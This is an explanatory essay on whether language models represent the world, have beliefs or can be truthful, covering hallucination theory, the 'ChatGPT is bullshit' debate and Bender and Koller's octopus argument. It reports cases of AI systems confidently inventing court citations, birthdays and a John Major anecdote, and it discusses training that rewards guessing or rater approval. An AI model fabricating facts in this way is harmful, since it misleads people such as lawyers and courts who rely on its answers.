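# Do language models represent the world or hold beliefs, and can they be truthful if they are not trying to?

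## What language models are trained to do, and the argument from there to truth

A language model is a computer program that assigns probabilities to the next piece of a text. Chat assistants such as ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini run on large language models, and people ask them about law, medicine and history. Some philosophers and computer scientists hold that a program built to continue text cannot represent the world or believe anything, so its statements are neither honest nor dishonest. Others reply that we can infer very little about what goes on inside a trained model from its training task. The dispute depends partly on how these programs work and partly on the meaning of words, such as "belief" and "truthful", that people use loosely in everyday speech.

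### How a model produces a sentence

In *Does ChatGPT Have a Mind?*, Goldstein and Levinstein (2026) trace how a language model continues the words "The cat sat on the". The model cuts the text into tokens, which are words or parts of words, and turns each token into a long list of numbers. At first the list for "cat" carries no information about its neighbours. The lists then pass through many layers. In each layer, a mechanism called attention adds information from earlier tokens to each token's list, so the numbers for "sat" may come to record that the cat was the subject. From the last token's list, the model computes a probability for every token that could come next, including "mat" and "aardvark". It then picks one of the more probable tokens, a step called sampling, adds it to the text, and repeats the computation.

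The probability of a complete text is then a product, with one factor for each token given all the tokens before it:

p(w₁ … wₙ) = p(w₁) × p(w₂ | w₁) × … × p(wₙ | w₁ … wₙ₋₁)

Any probability distribution over texts can be broken down into a series of predictions, each for the next word given the words before it. Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025) remark in *Why Language Models Hallucinate* that, from a statistical point of view, a model's producing one word at a time is no more significant than a person's doing so.

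The probabilities come from training. In the first stage, pre-training, developers feed the model existing text and compare its probabilities with the token that came next. If the text breaks off at "every unhappy family is unhappy in its own", the right token is "way". Developers usually measure the error as the negative logarithm of the probability the model gave the right token, which is about 0.7 for a probability of one in two and 4.6 for one in a hundred. An automatic procedure called gradient descent then adjusts the model's weights (the numbers that fix its behaviour) to reduce the error. Pre-training produces a "base model". According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), an assessment by more than a hundred independent experts, the process takes weeks or months on tens or hundreds of thousands of specialised chips.

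A base model continues text and does not necessarily answer questions as an assistant would. Shanahan (2022), in *Talking About Large Language Models*, points out that if a user types only a question about which country lies south of Rwanda, the most likely continuation need not be an answer. But scripts in which one speaker asks questions and another answers are common in the training text, so a developer can make an answer the likely continuation by placing a hidden preamble before the question that introduces a conversation between a user and a knowledgeable AI agent.

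Post-training, the second stage, does this job more thoroughly. Developers train the model further on chosen examples, reward it for responses that human raters prefer, and, in areas such as mathematics and programming, reward it for answers that are found to be correct when checked. They have also trained models to write out intermediate steps before answering. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* gives the example of a riddle about something that is dark in the morning light, lives up high until it is ground and sits dry until it is drowned. A system that did not write out such steps answered "sugar cube". A system that did so listed a pencil, coffee beans and a candle, compared them with the clues and settled on a coffee bean. The model produces these steps token by token, like the rest of its text.

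ChatGPT is a system that combines several models, including GPT-5, with a chat interface, content processing and web access. The distinction between model and system matters to Shanahan because he thinks it is a category mistake to attribute beliefs to the bare model. The idea that a whole system has beliefs at least makes sense to him, though he thinks simple question-answering systems don't qualify as having them.

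### Likely text and true text

Shanahan also gives three prompts that show how likelihood relates to truth. "The first person to walk on the Moon was" leads to "Neil Armstrong", "Twinkle twinkle" to "little star", and a sentence about where Frodo Baggins went after the ring was destroyed to "the Shire". To a reader, these are a fact about the world, the words of a rhyme and a fact within a novel. The base model does the same thing in all three cases, continuing the text in a statistically likely way.

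Often the likely continuation is also true, as with Armstrong. Kalai and colleagues show why the two must sometimes part, even if the training text contains no errors at all. Their argument converts writing into sorting. Take a collection of statements, half of them valid and half random errors, and count a statement as valid whenever the model gives it more than a certain probability. The share of errors in what the model writes then has a lower limit:

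error rate ≥ 2 × missorting rate − |V|/|E| − δ

Here |V| and |E| are the numbers of possible valid and erroneous statements, and δ measures how poorly the model's probabilities match the training text. For birthdays, both subtracted terms are small, since each person has one right date and 364 wrong ones. The missorting rate is large because no pattern connects people with their birthdays, so the model can't infer those missing from the training text. If a fifth of the birthdays in that text occur exactly once, we should expect the base model to invent at least a fifth of the birthdays it gives. A model that always wrote "I don't know" would escape the limit, but it would be very bad at predicting text. The researchers asked DeepSeek-V3 three times for Kalai's own birthday, telling it to answer only if it knew, and it gave three different wrong dates, all in the requested format.

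### Representation, content, belief, assertion

A *representation* is an internal state that stands for something, guides what its owner does, and can be accurate or inaccurate. For example, a woman crossing her bedroom in the dark is guided by an internal state that stands for the layout of the room. If someone has moved the chair, that state is inaccurate and she walks into the chair.

The *content* of a state or a sentence is what must be the case for it to be true. One string of words can have two contents. *The Outputs of Large Language Models are Meaningless* (Hattiangadi and Schoubye, 2025) gives the example "Frank hit the boy with the briefcase", which may mean that Frank swung the briefcase or that the boy was holding it. Unlike a sneeze, anything with this kind of content is *truth-apt*, meaning it can be true or false. There are rival theories of what gives an internal state its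 content, and this report discusses them with the Othello-GPT experiment.

*Belief* requires more than representation. Someone who believes that it is raining takes an umbrella, says "yes" if a friend asks about rain, and reconsiders on seeing a dry pavement. Believing something involves taking it to be true, acting and speaking accordingly, and responding to evidence, though accounts differ on which of these is essential. Goldstein and Levinstein describe two traditions. Interpretationists hold that a system has beliefs and desires if it behaves in complex ways that beliefs and desires explain best, whatever its internal structure. Representationalists also require internal states that play the right part in producing the behaviour.

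To *assert* something is to say it as true and so become answerable for it. *Assertion and Belief* (Zheng, Cao and colleagues, 2026) studies assertion through a puzzle from the philosopher G. E. Moore. "It is raining, but I don't believe that it is" could be true, since it often rains without a given person noticing. Yet nobody can sensibly assert it, because asserting the first half implies a belief that the second half denies. By contrast, a pupil asked to read out a line on her worksheet and comment on it can read "The side gate is closed" and sensibly add that she doesn't believe it, because she has said the line without asserting it. Most of the twelve language models tested distinguished the two cases. Their written reasoning suggested that they were applying a remembered rule about Moore's puzzle, and in any case recognising an assertion is not the same as making one. Philosophers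 disagree about whether models can make assertions.

### True, reliable, truthful, sincere

Two witnesses to a robbery describe the green car that left the scene at night. The first saw it under yellow street lamps, took it for blue, and says so in court. The second believes it was his brother's car, which is blue, and swears it was green to protect his brother. The first witness is sincere but says something false, while the second is lying but says something true. *Truth* here is a property of a statement, and depends on what the statement says and what colour the car was. *Sincerity* means saying what one believes, whatever colour the car was.

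The court can't infer from either verdict how far to trust the same witness about something else. For that it needs to know the witness's *reliability*, which is how regularly a source gets a particular kind of question right. The first witness may be excellent at identifying colours by day but poor at it at night.

*Truthfulness* means reliably saying what is true and avoiding what is false, whatever one believes. It is close to reliability, and people often treat the two as the same, but they differ when a source can decline to answer. Suppose two assistants are each asked a hundred questions. One answers them all and gets ninety right, while the other answers eighty, all correctly, and says it doesn't know the rest. The first is more useful to someone who wants as many right answers as possible, but the second has the better claim to be truthful because it said nothing false, while the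 first gave ten false answers. Most of the tests that developers use to compare models would rank the first higher because, as Kalai and colleagues complain, they give a point for a right answer and nothing for either a wrong one or an "I don't know". Developers who tune their models to such tests encourage guessing, which is how the researchers explain why invented facts survive post-training.

Truthfulness in this sense does not require sincerity. A habitual liar whose beliefs were always false would be truthful if his lies always turned out to be true, even though he never said what he believed. This is an odd use of the word in ordinary English, but it lets us describe a speaker's record without making any claim about the speaker's mind.

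### The inference in four steps

Shanahan supplies much of the reasoning that leads from training to truth. He argues that a bare model predicts sequences of words. Some of these sequences express propositions, but their special relation to truth is apparent only to the people who ask the questions or who provided the training text. In his view, the model has no notion of truth or falsehood and, properly speaking, no beliefs. He allows that it might be right to say some future system has beliefs, and he takes no stand on whether a model's words have meaning. Other philosophers go further. Some charge that ChatGPT produces bullshit, in the sense of speech without concern for truth, and some claim that its output means nothing.

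1. Training makes a language model produce likely text; it does not train the model to represent the world.
2. So the model does not represent the world.
3. So it has no beliefs and is indifferent to truth.
4. So nobody can assess what it says for truth or for sincerity.

The first step is hardly disputed for pre-training. Goldstein and Levinstein, who argue that language models do represent the world, agree that pre-training puts no direct pressure on them to do so. But the step applies to the assistants people actually use only if post-training leaves the aim unchanged. Shanahan thought it roughly did. In his example, a base model given the words "Boris Frump is a", about an imaginary politician, might continue with either a compliment or a crude insult, while a model that had learned from raters' preferences might call him "a well-known politician". On Shanahan's account, the second model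 still produces likely words, but ones that raters would approve of. He was writing before developers relied as heavily as they now do on rewarding correct answers, and the comparison of training for approval with training for accuracy tests whether his description still fits.

The argument gets from its first step to its second by moving from what training rewards to what it produces. *Mechanistic Indicators of Understanding in Large Language Models* (2025) objects that the training objective reveals little about how a model meets it. *LLMs are Not Just Next Token Predictors* (2024) similarly argues that although developers build and train models by next-token prediction, it does not follow that the models are only next-token predictors. A defender of the inference therefore needs another premise. One candidate is that a system represents only what its training rewarded it for representing.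 This premise would have to rule out a model representing things because doing so helps it predict text, as when a grasp of physics helps it predict the words of a physics textbook. The test case is Othello-GPT, a model trained only on lists of moves in a board game. Another candidate is that text alone cannot connect a system with the things the text is about. The case to examine for this premise is a thought experiment about an octopus that listens in on a telegraph cable.

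The third step draws two conclusions at once. If belief requires representation, a system without representations has no beliefs. Representationalists accept that requirement, but interpretationists need not. Interpretationists look for evidence of belief in behaviour, and *Beliefs and Behavior in Language Models* (2026) reports that highly capable models, unlike some early ones, act coherently enough that describing them as having beliefs predicts their behaviour well. It adds that a sceptic could accept all of these results and still deny that the models believe anything. The cases of diagnoses, bets and the party game Werewolf cover evidence of this kind. Attempts to read truth and falsehood from a model's internal activity look for the inner states that representationalists require. Shanahan holds that a system can have beliefs about the world only if it can revise beliefs in the light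 of evidence from the world, and experiments that train models on false facts bear on that condition. A game of twenty questions raises the further problem of whether the believer would be the model or a character in whose voice it writes.

Showing that a language model has no beliefs is not enough to show that it is indifferent to truth. A stone has no beliefs, but we don't call it indifferent. A language model is indifferent to truth only if lacking concern for truth is enough for indifference, or if the model has aims and truth is not among them. Training for accuracy is relevant to the second condition because it might make truth one of the model's aims.

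The fourth step has to treat sincerity and truth separately. Sincerity means saying what one believes, so if the third step is right that models have no beliefs, they can be neither sincere nor insincere, and no further premise is needed. This conclusion can be tested on cases where a model under pressure contradicts what other evidence suggests it takes to be true.

A statement can be true even if the speaker does not believe it, as the second witness's was. To deny that a model's output can be true, one therefore has to argue that the output has no content, as Hattiangadi and Schoubye do. In one of their examples, Sita mistakes a piece of sports equipment stuck in a window for a flying mammal and says, "A bat is stuck in the window." Everyone else can see what the object is and takes her to mean the sports equipment. They think most people would still judge that she has said something false,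 and if so, her intention has fixed what her words mean. They conclude that a system without such intentions produces meaningless sentences, although readers may still gain true beliefs, and even knowledge, from them. Philosophers who reject this conclusion can hold that a model's words get their meaning from the linguistic community in which it operates, whether or not the model has a psychology. The octopus case is a test of that reply too. Thermometers and reference books, which nobody credits with beliefs, are the test cases for whether a source can be truthful without caring about truth.

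## Invented court cases and the charge that ChatGPT is bullshit

Roberto Mata sued the airline Avianca after a metal serving cart struck and injured him. Avianca asked a federal court in New York to dismiss the claim, and Mata's lawyers replied with a brief citing earlier court decisions, six of which did not exist. Steven Schwartz, who researched the brief, had used ChatGPT to look for precedents, and it had made up those six. His colleague Peter LoDuca signed the brief without properly checking the citations.

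Avianca's lawyers could not find the decisions, so the court ordered Mata's lawyers to produce them. LoDuca filed excerpts from the invented opinions. Mata's lawyers began to admit what had happened only on 25 May 2023, after Judge P. Kevin Castel ordered one of them to show why the court should not sanction him. In June Castel ordered the two men and their firm to pay $5,000 and to write to each judge named as the author of an invented opinion, according to ABA Journal's *Lawyers who 'doubled down' and defended ChatGPT's fake cases must pay $5K*.

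In his sanctions order in *Mata v. Avianca*, Castel saw nothing inherently improper in lawyers using a reliable AI tool, but he held that they must make sure their filings are accurate. He suggested that he might not have sanctioned these lawyers if they had told the truth soon after Avianca questioned the citations. Ambrogi (2023), in *Court imposes sanctions on lawyers who filed bogus cases*, quotes his finding that they acted in bad faith, through "conscious avoidance" and misleading statements to the court. Because the ruling concerned lawyers who stood by ChatGPT's output despite having reason to doubt it, Castel did not have to decide what ChatGPT itself had been doing.

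One lawsuit cannot show how often language models invent citations, but it is easy to see why they would. Citations are like the birthdays that Kalai and colleagues discuss, because no pattern connects a case with the volume and page where it appears.

We can say that the citations were false and that ChatGPT was an unreliable source of case law without supposing that it has a mind. Many people went further and said that ChatGPT had lied or hallucinated. Michael Townsen Hicks, James Humphries and Joe Slater, philosophers at the University of Glasgow, think both words are wrong. In *ChatGPT is bullshit* (*Ethics and Information Technology*, 2024), they cite the Mata case as an example of language models' trouble with truth and argue that "bullshit" is the accurate name for what these models produce.

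### Frankfurt's bullshitter

They take the word from the philosopher Harry Frankfurt, whose essay *On Bullshit* appeared in 1986 and as a book in 2005. For Frankfurt, a liar has to keep track of what he thinks is true in order to lead others away from it, whereas a bullshitter doesn't care whether what he says is true. Fisher (2024) gives the example of a politician who tells the people of a town that they are what makes it wonderful. He may happen to be right, but he doesn't know or care whether he is (the town may owe everything to its natural resources). He doesn't much mind whether they believe him either, as long as they think he is sincere. Frankfurt thought such speech a greater enemy of truth than lying, because a liar defies the authority of truth while a bullshitter ignores it.

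The politician is indifferent to whether his remark is true, and he also hides this indifference. Frankfurt wavers over whether bullshit requires both. In a passage quoted in Language Log's *ChatGPT is bullshit*, he writes that the bullshitter's only indispensable mark is that he "misrepresents what he is up to". Elsewhere he calls a lack of concern with truth the defining feature, and some of his own examples involve no pretence. In one, Fania Pascal, ill in bed, told her friend Ludwig Wittgenstein that she felt like a dog that had been run over. She was surely not trying to deceive him about how much she knew of dogs' feelings. *Epistemically exploitative bullshit* points out that many later philosophers have dropped the deception condition.

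Hicks and his co-authors keep both versions. They define bullshit as any utterance whose speaker is indifferent to whether it is true. *Hard* bullshit is also intended to mislead the audience about what the speaker is up to, as when a student who hasn't done the reading writes an essay meant to look learned. *Soft* bullshit lacks that intention, as when someone talks for the sake of talking, without caring whether any of it is true.

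### The argument by cases

Hicks, Humphries and Slater are confident only that ChatGPT produces soft bullshit. They base this on how developers build language models, which in their view are meant to produce convincing text and are "not designed to represent the world at all." They grant that a model can be right more often than chance, because people are, and so true sentences will often be the likely ones. The same goes for a human bullshitter, whose talk convinces people partly because some of it is true.

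They don't want the charge to depend on whether ChatGPT has a mind, so they argue by cases:

1. Either ChatGPT has intentions or it does not.
2. If it has none, it does not intend to convey truths.
3. If it has some, they follow its design, and developers designed it to produce text that passes for human, not text that is accurate. So again it does not intend to convey truths.
4. Either way, then, it is indifferent to whether what it writes is true, and its output is at least soft bullshit.

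The argument needs further premises to be valid, because a liar also doesn't intend to convey truths, yet isn't indifferent to them. If ChatGPT has no intentions, it can't be a liar, but a defender of the argument must then explain why something without intentions counts as indifferent. If it does have intentions, the argument works only if its sole aim is to produce convincing text, which depends on what developers train it to do. The Othello-GPT experiment tests a separate inference, that a model not designed to represent the world does not represent it.

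The charge of hard bullshit also requires something like an intention to mislead, and Hicks and his co-authors offer two ways to credit ChatGPT with one. The first treats training as similar to artificial selection, and draws on philosophers who explain what a state of mind is about by what selection favoured it for doing. If training selected ChatGPT for imitating a human speaker, then presenting itself as a human speaker is its function, and perhaps its intention. The second way follows Daniel Dennett, who proposed that we may attribute beliefs and desires to a system whenever doing so helps us predict its behaviour. They argue that we will predict ChatGPT's behaviour badly if we assume it wants to convey truths, and better if we assume it wants to pass for a normal conversational partner. They admit that both arguments rest on contested views about the mind.

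They also consider whether the bullshitter might be the user. They argue that a student who hands in an essay ChatGPT wrote doesn't care whether it is true, because a student who did care would not use a program notorious for inventing sources. Mark Liberman, writing on Language Log, suggests that we see such programs as "Frankfurtian bullshit by proxy". This idea fits the start of the Mata case badly, since a lawyer whose opponent will look up every citation has good reason to want real ones, and nothing in the order suggests that Schwartz set out to cite decisions that didn't exist. It fits the lawyers' later conduct better. What Castel called their conscious avoidance is much closer to Frankfurt's indifference, but it came after ChatGPT had invented the cases.

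### Why not "lie" or "hallucination"

Hicks and his co-authors reject the word "lie" because, on a traditional definition, a liar makes a statement he believes to be false, intending someone else to believe it. A system without beliefs cannot do that. Even a system with beliefs would not be lying in a case like Mata's unless it believed the decisions were invented.

"ChatGPT is bullshit" rejects the word "hallucination" because a person who hallucinates seems to perceive something that is not there, and a language model does not perceive. The paper adds that the word suggests a malfunction. A hallucinating person's senses are not working normally, but a model produces false sentences by the same process as true ones. The paper also objects to "confabulation", which some writers prefer, because it suggests that the model fills gaps with fiction only when it gets something wrong. It warns that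 people who think a model misperceives the world will try to give it better inputs, such as a database, and argues that the model will use these, too, to make its text more convincing.

The dispute over the word "hallucination" is older than their paper. Smith, Greaves and Panch (2023) called for more careful metaphors in *Hallucination or Confabulation?*. More recently, *Large language models as cognitive shortcuts* objected to "bullshit" as well. It argues that the word falsely suggests an agent with a stance towards truth, just as "hallucination" falsely suggests a perceiver.

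Engineers can reply that their use of "hallucination" doesn't imply a theory of perception. OpenAI's announcement of the work by Kalai and colleagues, quoted in Wyatt's *Output first*, defines hallucinations as cases where a model confidently gives an untrue answer. That definition describes the output, not the process behind it. The same process does produce both true and false sentences, which counts against anyone who thinks a special malfunction lies behind each false one, but we can still have a word for the false ones. A thermometer with a fixed error of two degrees produces every reading in the same way, and its owner still needs to know that the readings are wrong.

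### Is a thing that cannot care indifferent?

If ChatGPT has no mind, its supposed indifference to the truth is just the absence of any attitude. Hicks and his co-authors recognize the problem that a rock can't care about the truth either, and calling rocks bullshitters would be absurd. They answer that ChatGPT, unlike a rock, produces text and seems to perform speech acts independently of its users and designers. It also differs from a pen or a dictionary because its designers built it to produce convincing text.

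This answer explains why we are tempted to accuse ChatGPT and not a rock, but only by pointing to what ChatGPT produces. ChatGPT's lack of concern for truth is the same as the rock's. Soft bullshit, by definition, requires an indifferent speaker, and there are doubts about whether ChatGPT is indifferent and whether it is a speaker.

Fisher observes that one could take indifference to require a positive attitude, like that of a person who has considered whether something matters and decided it doesn't. That seems too strict, since Frankfurt's bullshitter may never have thought about truth. A middle position is that only something capable of caring can be indifferent. As Wyatt reports, the philosophers Gunkel and Coghlan point out that a human bullshitter is capable of caring whether his claims are true, whereas it is highly contentious whether a language model is. Similarly, we call a person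 who can't see blind, but we don't call a wall blind. If "indifferent" works the same way, Hicks and his co-authors can't infer that ChatGPT is indifferent from its mindlessness alone, and would first have to show that it is the sort of thing that could have cared.

*The Polite Liar* (2025) avoids the problem by locating the indifference in training. On this account, a system is already bullshitting if its reward function (the rule that scores its responses during training) ignores truth, and there can be bullshit without a bullshitter. This makes the charge easy to understand but limits it to systems whose training ignores truth. *Machine Bullshit* (2025) tries to measure indifference in a model's behaviour, and its findings belong with the evidence on training for approval.

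Even if lacking an attitude is enough for indifference, Fisher develops a further doubt, which is that a language model may not be a speaker at all. On the usual view, which goes back to the philosopher Paul Grice, a speaker says something only if she has the right intentions. Stones on a beach may happen to spell "hi", but nobody has said anything. If a language model has no intentions, it doesn't say anything either, so it cannot be indifferent to the truth of what it says. Calling it a bullshitter would then treat a machine as a person, which is the same mistake that critics of the word "hallucination" complain about.

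Hicks and his co-authors write in a footnote that even if a chatbot's outputs are strictly meaningless, we can still usefully talk as if they expressed propositions. Perhaps we can, but then we are also only talking as if the chatbot were bullshitting, which is a weaker claim than their title makes. They would do better to defend another view they mention, that ChatGPT's sentences mean what they ordinarily mean in English. Fisher allows that in one sense of "say" a sentence's conventional meaning settles what it says. But that gives ChatGPT's sentences content without making ChatGPT a speaker, and the charge of bullshit was about a speaker's attitude.

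*Chatbot apologies* (2025) points out that the charge of bullshit has force only where the audience is entitled to expect the truth, whoever is speaking. Nobody expects an apology to track the truth as an assertion does, so it makes little sense to condemn a chatbot's apology for indifference to truth.

### John Major and the pond

Fisher therefore rewrites the definition so that it no longer mentions speakers or attitudes. On her version, a language model engages in "mindless bullshitting" when it answers a fact-seeking prompt with propositional content (content that can be true or false) that it has not assessed for truth or falsity. Her test for assessment is procedural and asks whether available information that would confirm or refute the content constrains the model's output.

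ChatGPT's reply in Mata's case meets the definition if ChatGPT was continuing text with no check on the result. Schwartz wanted facts, and the reply contained names, courts and quotations. The same words would not have been bullshit if a novelist had asked for six imaginary precedents for a courtroom scene, because she would not have wanted or expected reliable information.

In October 2023 Fisher asked ChatGPT to describe the time John Major, the British prime minister from 1990 to 1997, fell in a pond. She knew of no such incident. ChatGPT replied that it had happened in the summer of 1992 at a local event or garden party. It said that Major had stepped too close to the edge, which foliage or uneven ground probably hid, and that he had come out soaked and smiling while photographers took pictures. In November she gave it the same prompt, and it answered that no such incident was widely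 known or documented and that she might be misremembering.

ChatGPT seemed to Fisher to have since begun checking its answers. But she adds in a footnote that this was apparently not so, since other users still got false accounts from the same or similar prompts. Two replies could not have settled the question, because a chatbot picks its words partly at random and might have given both answers on the same day. The example does show what a reply looks like when a model does not simply go along with a false assumption in a question. Fisher needs only to show that this is possible, since she is arguing that models *can* avoid bullshitting.

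She describes several ways to build in a check. A developer could hold back a draft answer, compare it with texts online, and remove or flag whatever doesn't match. A model could also pass the question to another program before answering. For example, ChatGPT can send a question about the distance between two cities to Wolfram|Alpha, which computes it from their coordinates, and put the result in its reply. In retrieval-augmented generation, a model searches outside sources and draws on what it finds.

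Fisher does not require a model's check to be a good one. A model that relied on a bad encyclopaedia would say many false things, but she would not call it a bullshitter, just as we don't call people bullshitters for believing poor evidence. She also imagines a model that assesses its outputs and releases only those it has found to be false, which would be closer to lying. Her definition follows Frankfurt in separating disregard for truth from error.

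The word "assessed" in Fisher's definition is hard to interpret. If someone asks you for the capital of France, you say "Paris" without checking anything. Fisher could reply that you assessed the matter when you learned it. But then a model might also count as having assessed its answers in advance, if developers had trained it with rewards for correct ones. It is unclear whether her definition allows this, or whether a model assesses truth if the computation that picks its next word is sensitive to whether a statement is true. Fisher writes only that, "as far as we know", language models do not assess truth. Attempts to read truth and falsehood from a model's internal activity bear directly on that premise.

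### Judging what comes out

Gunkel and Coghlan (2025), whose objections Wyatt sets out in the slides of a talk, agree with Hicks, Humphries and Slater that language models produce bullshit at least some of the time. But they think the fault lies in certain outputs rather than in an attitude behind all of them, for three reasons. First, some models fine-tuned for correctness appear to track truth, so it is misleading to call them wholly indifferent to it, even though they still sometimes write things that are false, illogical or only seemingly profound. Second, an account based on outputs avoids comparing a model with a person who could have cared about the truth. Third, it lets us call some of a model's outputs bullshit without condemning them all.

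Wyatt illustrates the last reason with two cases. In the first, he asks ChatGPT for five recent articles on a theory of truth, and none of those it lists exist. In the second, he asks Claude to act as a severe referee for a draft paper, and it finds serious flaws he had missed. It would be natural to call the list bullshit, but odd to call the referee report that. The account given by Hicks and his co-authors implies that both are bullshit, because the same indifference produced both. They accept this implication and hold that a model's errors reveal that it is bullshitting even when it is right.

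Gunkel and Coghlan don't spell out their own account in detail, so Wyatt supplies one, starting from Florian Cova's work. Cova describes bullshit as something that seems valuable at first but turns out on a closer look to be empty. For example, a tourist in Nice points at a dish on a menu, and the waiter says it is the Prince of the Seas in his Sauce of the Fruits of Provence. The dish is sardines in oil. Whoever named it kept track of what was in it, and a seasoned diner might even have guessed, but the name is still bullshit. Wyatt simplifies Cova's idea to say that an assertion offered as a contribution to an inquiry is bullshit if and only if it furthers none of the inquiry's aims.

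Wyatt's definition gives the right verdict on both of his cases, but it loses a distinction that Frankfurt's notion drew well, between honest mistakes and lucky bluffs. If a careful historian relies on a forged letter, her claim may do nothing to further her inquiry, and the definition then counts her honest mistake as bullshit. Yet a student who bluffs in an exam and happens to give the right answer may not have produced any bullshit. The definition also applies only to *assertions*, so anyone who applies it to a language model must either show that models assert things or find another word.

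The two approaches also differ in practice. Invented and real citations look alike, so a lawyer reading ChatGPT's list of precedents needs to know whether to trust it before she looks anything up. With an account of outputs, she can identify the worthless citations only after checking them, whereas the warning from Hicks and his co-authors comes in time. But the warning is useful because ChatGPT is unreliable on case law, and she could heed it without having any opinion on whether ChatGPT was indifferent to the truth. Wyatt does not regard Gunkel and Coghlan's reasons as decisive, and thinks a subtler account of the process might answer two of them.

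### What a language model is for

D. W. Tigard, in *On bullshit, large language models, and the need to curb your enthusiasm* (2025), argues that the critics conclude too quickly that language models bullshit. According to a summary of his paper on the blog Nexus of Ethics, Psychology, Morality, Philosophy and Health Care, the outputs may resemble bullshit, but a language model is not a bullshitter because it lacks the intentions and aims that Frankfurt attributes to human ones. This is an objection to the claim that language models produce hard bullshit. Hicks and his co-authors introduced soft bullshit to cover speech without such aims, so Tigard's objection applies to their main claim only if soft bullshit should not count as bullshit.

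In *Has the world gone botshit crazy?*, Routledge (2025) likewise argues that all the earlier replies, by Fisher, Tigard, and Gunkel and Coghlan, either fail to address the argument that ChatGPT is bullshit on its own terms or address it only in part. He thinks the argument has implausible implications and is incoherent in its broader aims, and that we can learn something about the functions of language models from its failure. He draws on several philosophical theories of function, including one Larry Wright proposed in 1973, on which a thing's function is the effect that explains why it is there. Hearts make a noise and pump blood, but their function is to pump blood because that is why animals have them.

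Whatever Routledge makes of it, a theory of this type can be used both for and against the argument Hicks and his co-authors make. They rely on something very like it when they say that a process resembling artificial selection gave ChatGPT the function of imitating human speech. But if selection fixes a model's function, a different selection can give it a different one. If developers keep the versions of a model that answer correctly and discard the others, then giving correct answers is part of why the model is as it is, and by the same reasoning part of its function.

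For this reason, parts of the argument by cases are now dated. "ChatGPT is bullshit" described training as word prediction with relatively little input from human researchers. That was already a simplification, and developers have since come to rely on rewards for answers that pass a check. The paper described training in step-by-step reasoning, which is now common, as something OpenAI was planning, and expressed doubt that it would fully solve the problem. It also said that connecting a model to a database or search engine did not work very well, citing 2023 tests in which GPT-4 often failed to put a problem in a form that Wolfram|Alpha could accept. Those tests can't show how well current systems use the web. Fisher's remark that unchecked generation is a model's default mode likewise fits a bare model better than a product that searches before it answers.

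If ChatGPT has no intentions, the argument applies to older and newer versions alike, because a system without a mind intends nothing, however its developers trained it. But the argument then still needs support for two claims: that having no intentions amounts to being indifferent to the truth, and that ChatGPT is a speaker. If ChatGPT does have intentions, the argument needs an up-to-date account of what training rewards. A further question about training is whether rewards for accuracy could give a model the aim of telling the truth, or only a tendency to do so.

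Hicks, Humphries and Slater also hoped that the ruder word "bullshit" would discourage misplaced trust in these systems. They wrote that the public and policymakers decide how to treat the systems partly based on metaphors. In *ChatGPT is not bullshit*, a piece for *Times Higher Education*, Routledge argues that the word does harm in education, because it fits badly with what teachers now regard as good practice and undermines efforts to reduce the damage that the tools can do. He asks instead for memorable concepts that target specific kinds of bad output or use. "Invented citation" is one such concept. A lawyer who has it in mind knows what to look up before she signs a brief, and she can apply it without deciding whether ChatGPT cares about anything.

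## The octopus on the telegraph cable: do a model's words refer to anything?

A lawyer who calls one of ChatGPT's citations invented means that the court decision it seems to name does not exist. Avianca's lawyers could check the citations because the words in them seemed to stand for courts, judges and airlines. Philosophers call this link between a word and a thing *reference*. If "Madrid" refers to a city, then "Madrid is the capital of Portugal" is false because that city is not Portugal's capital. But if a language model's words refer to nothing, the same sentence from a chatbot is neither true nor false.

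The computational linguists Bender and Koller (2020) gave the best-known argument for doubting that a language model's words refer to anything. In *Climbing towards NLU*, they argue that nothing can learn meaning from form alone, even in principle. They define form as anything observable in language, such as marks, bytes or movements of the mouth, and meaning as a relation between form and something outside language, above all what a speaker intends to communicate. *Beyond Hooking Onto the World* (2026) grants that language models plainly don't refer if reference requires the kind of involvement with the world that people have, but asks whether human reference might be only one kind.

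### The islanders and the catapult

Two English speakers are stranded on neighbouring islands and talk by telegraph, over a cable on the seabed that an octopus taps. The octopus is superintelligent, but it knows no English and can't see the islands, so it can only learn which signals tend to follow which. Eventually it cuts the cable and answers one islander in the other's place. It manages small talk well. Then the islander invents a catapult for coconuts and wants to discuss how to build one, and the octopus, which has never encountered a coconut, has no suitable reply.

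Bender and Koller make the octopus superintelligent so that nobody can blame its failure on stupidity. They think it fails because it has only ever had the signals. They assume that knowing every pattern among the signals is not the same as knowing what any of them means, which follows from their definition of meaning. They also assume that even a superintelligence couldn't work out from the messages what the islands are like, which is much less obvious.

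Their prediction about the catapult has held up poorly. Coelho Mollo and Millière (2023), in *The Vector Grounding Problem*, observe that language models often give plausible replies to questions about coconut catapults. This doesn't refute the story, because a language model has read far more than the small talk of two castaways. But it led Coelho Mollo and Millière to change the story so that the octopus always finds a suitable reply and the islanders may never notice the switch. Even then, they say, its messages intuitively have no meaning of their own, only the meaning the islanders read into them. Their version better tests whether the messages mean anything, because it doesn't depend on how well the octopus performs.

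Goldstein and Levinstein have no strong judgment about what the octopus can represent. They think it clearly carries information about the catapult, because the octopus can predict what the islanders will say about the catapult (Bender and Koller would dispute even that). But the story doesn't specify whether the octopus has an internal state that stands for the catapult and shapes its replies, or whether a process like natural selection fitted it to track catapults. A capable enough octopus might also form hypotheses about what kind of world would produce the messages, as scientists form hypotheses about things too small to see.

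Bender and Koller reasonably leave open what the octopus represents. They specify what goes into it and what comes out, but what it represents depends on what happens in between. Researchers can look inside a language model, as they did with Othello-GPT. Whether the octopus's *words* refer is a separate question, and we may be able to answer it without knowing what the octopus has in mind.

### Ants and Luke

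In 1981 the philosopher Hilary Putnam imagined an ant crawling over sand and leaving a track that happens to look like Winston Churchill. The ant has never seen Churchill and isn't trying to draw him, so Putnam concluded that the track doesn't depict him, despite the resemblance. Similarly, looking like an English sentence may not be enough to give a model's output meaning.

Mandelkern and Linzen (2023), in *Do Language Models' Words Refer?*, adapt the example. At a picnic, ants leave a pattern that looks like the sentence "Peano proved that arithmetic is incomplete". Luke, who is taking a logic class, texts you the same words. The ants have said nothing, but Luke has said something false about the mathematician Giuseppe Peano, since Kurt Gödel proved that arithmetic is incomplete.

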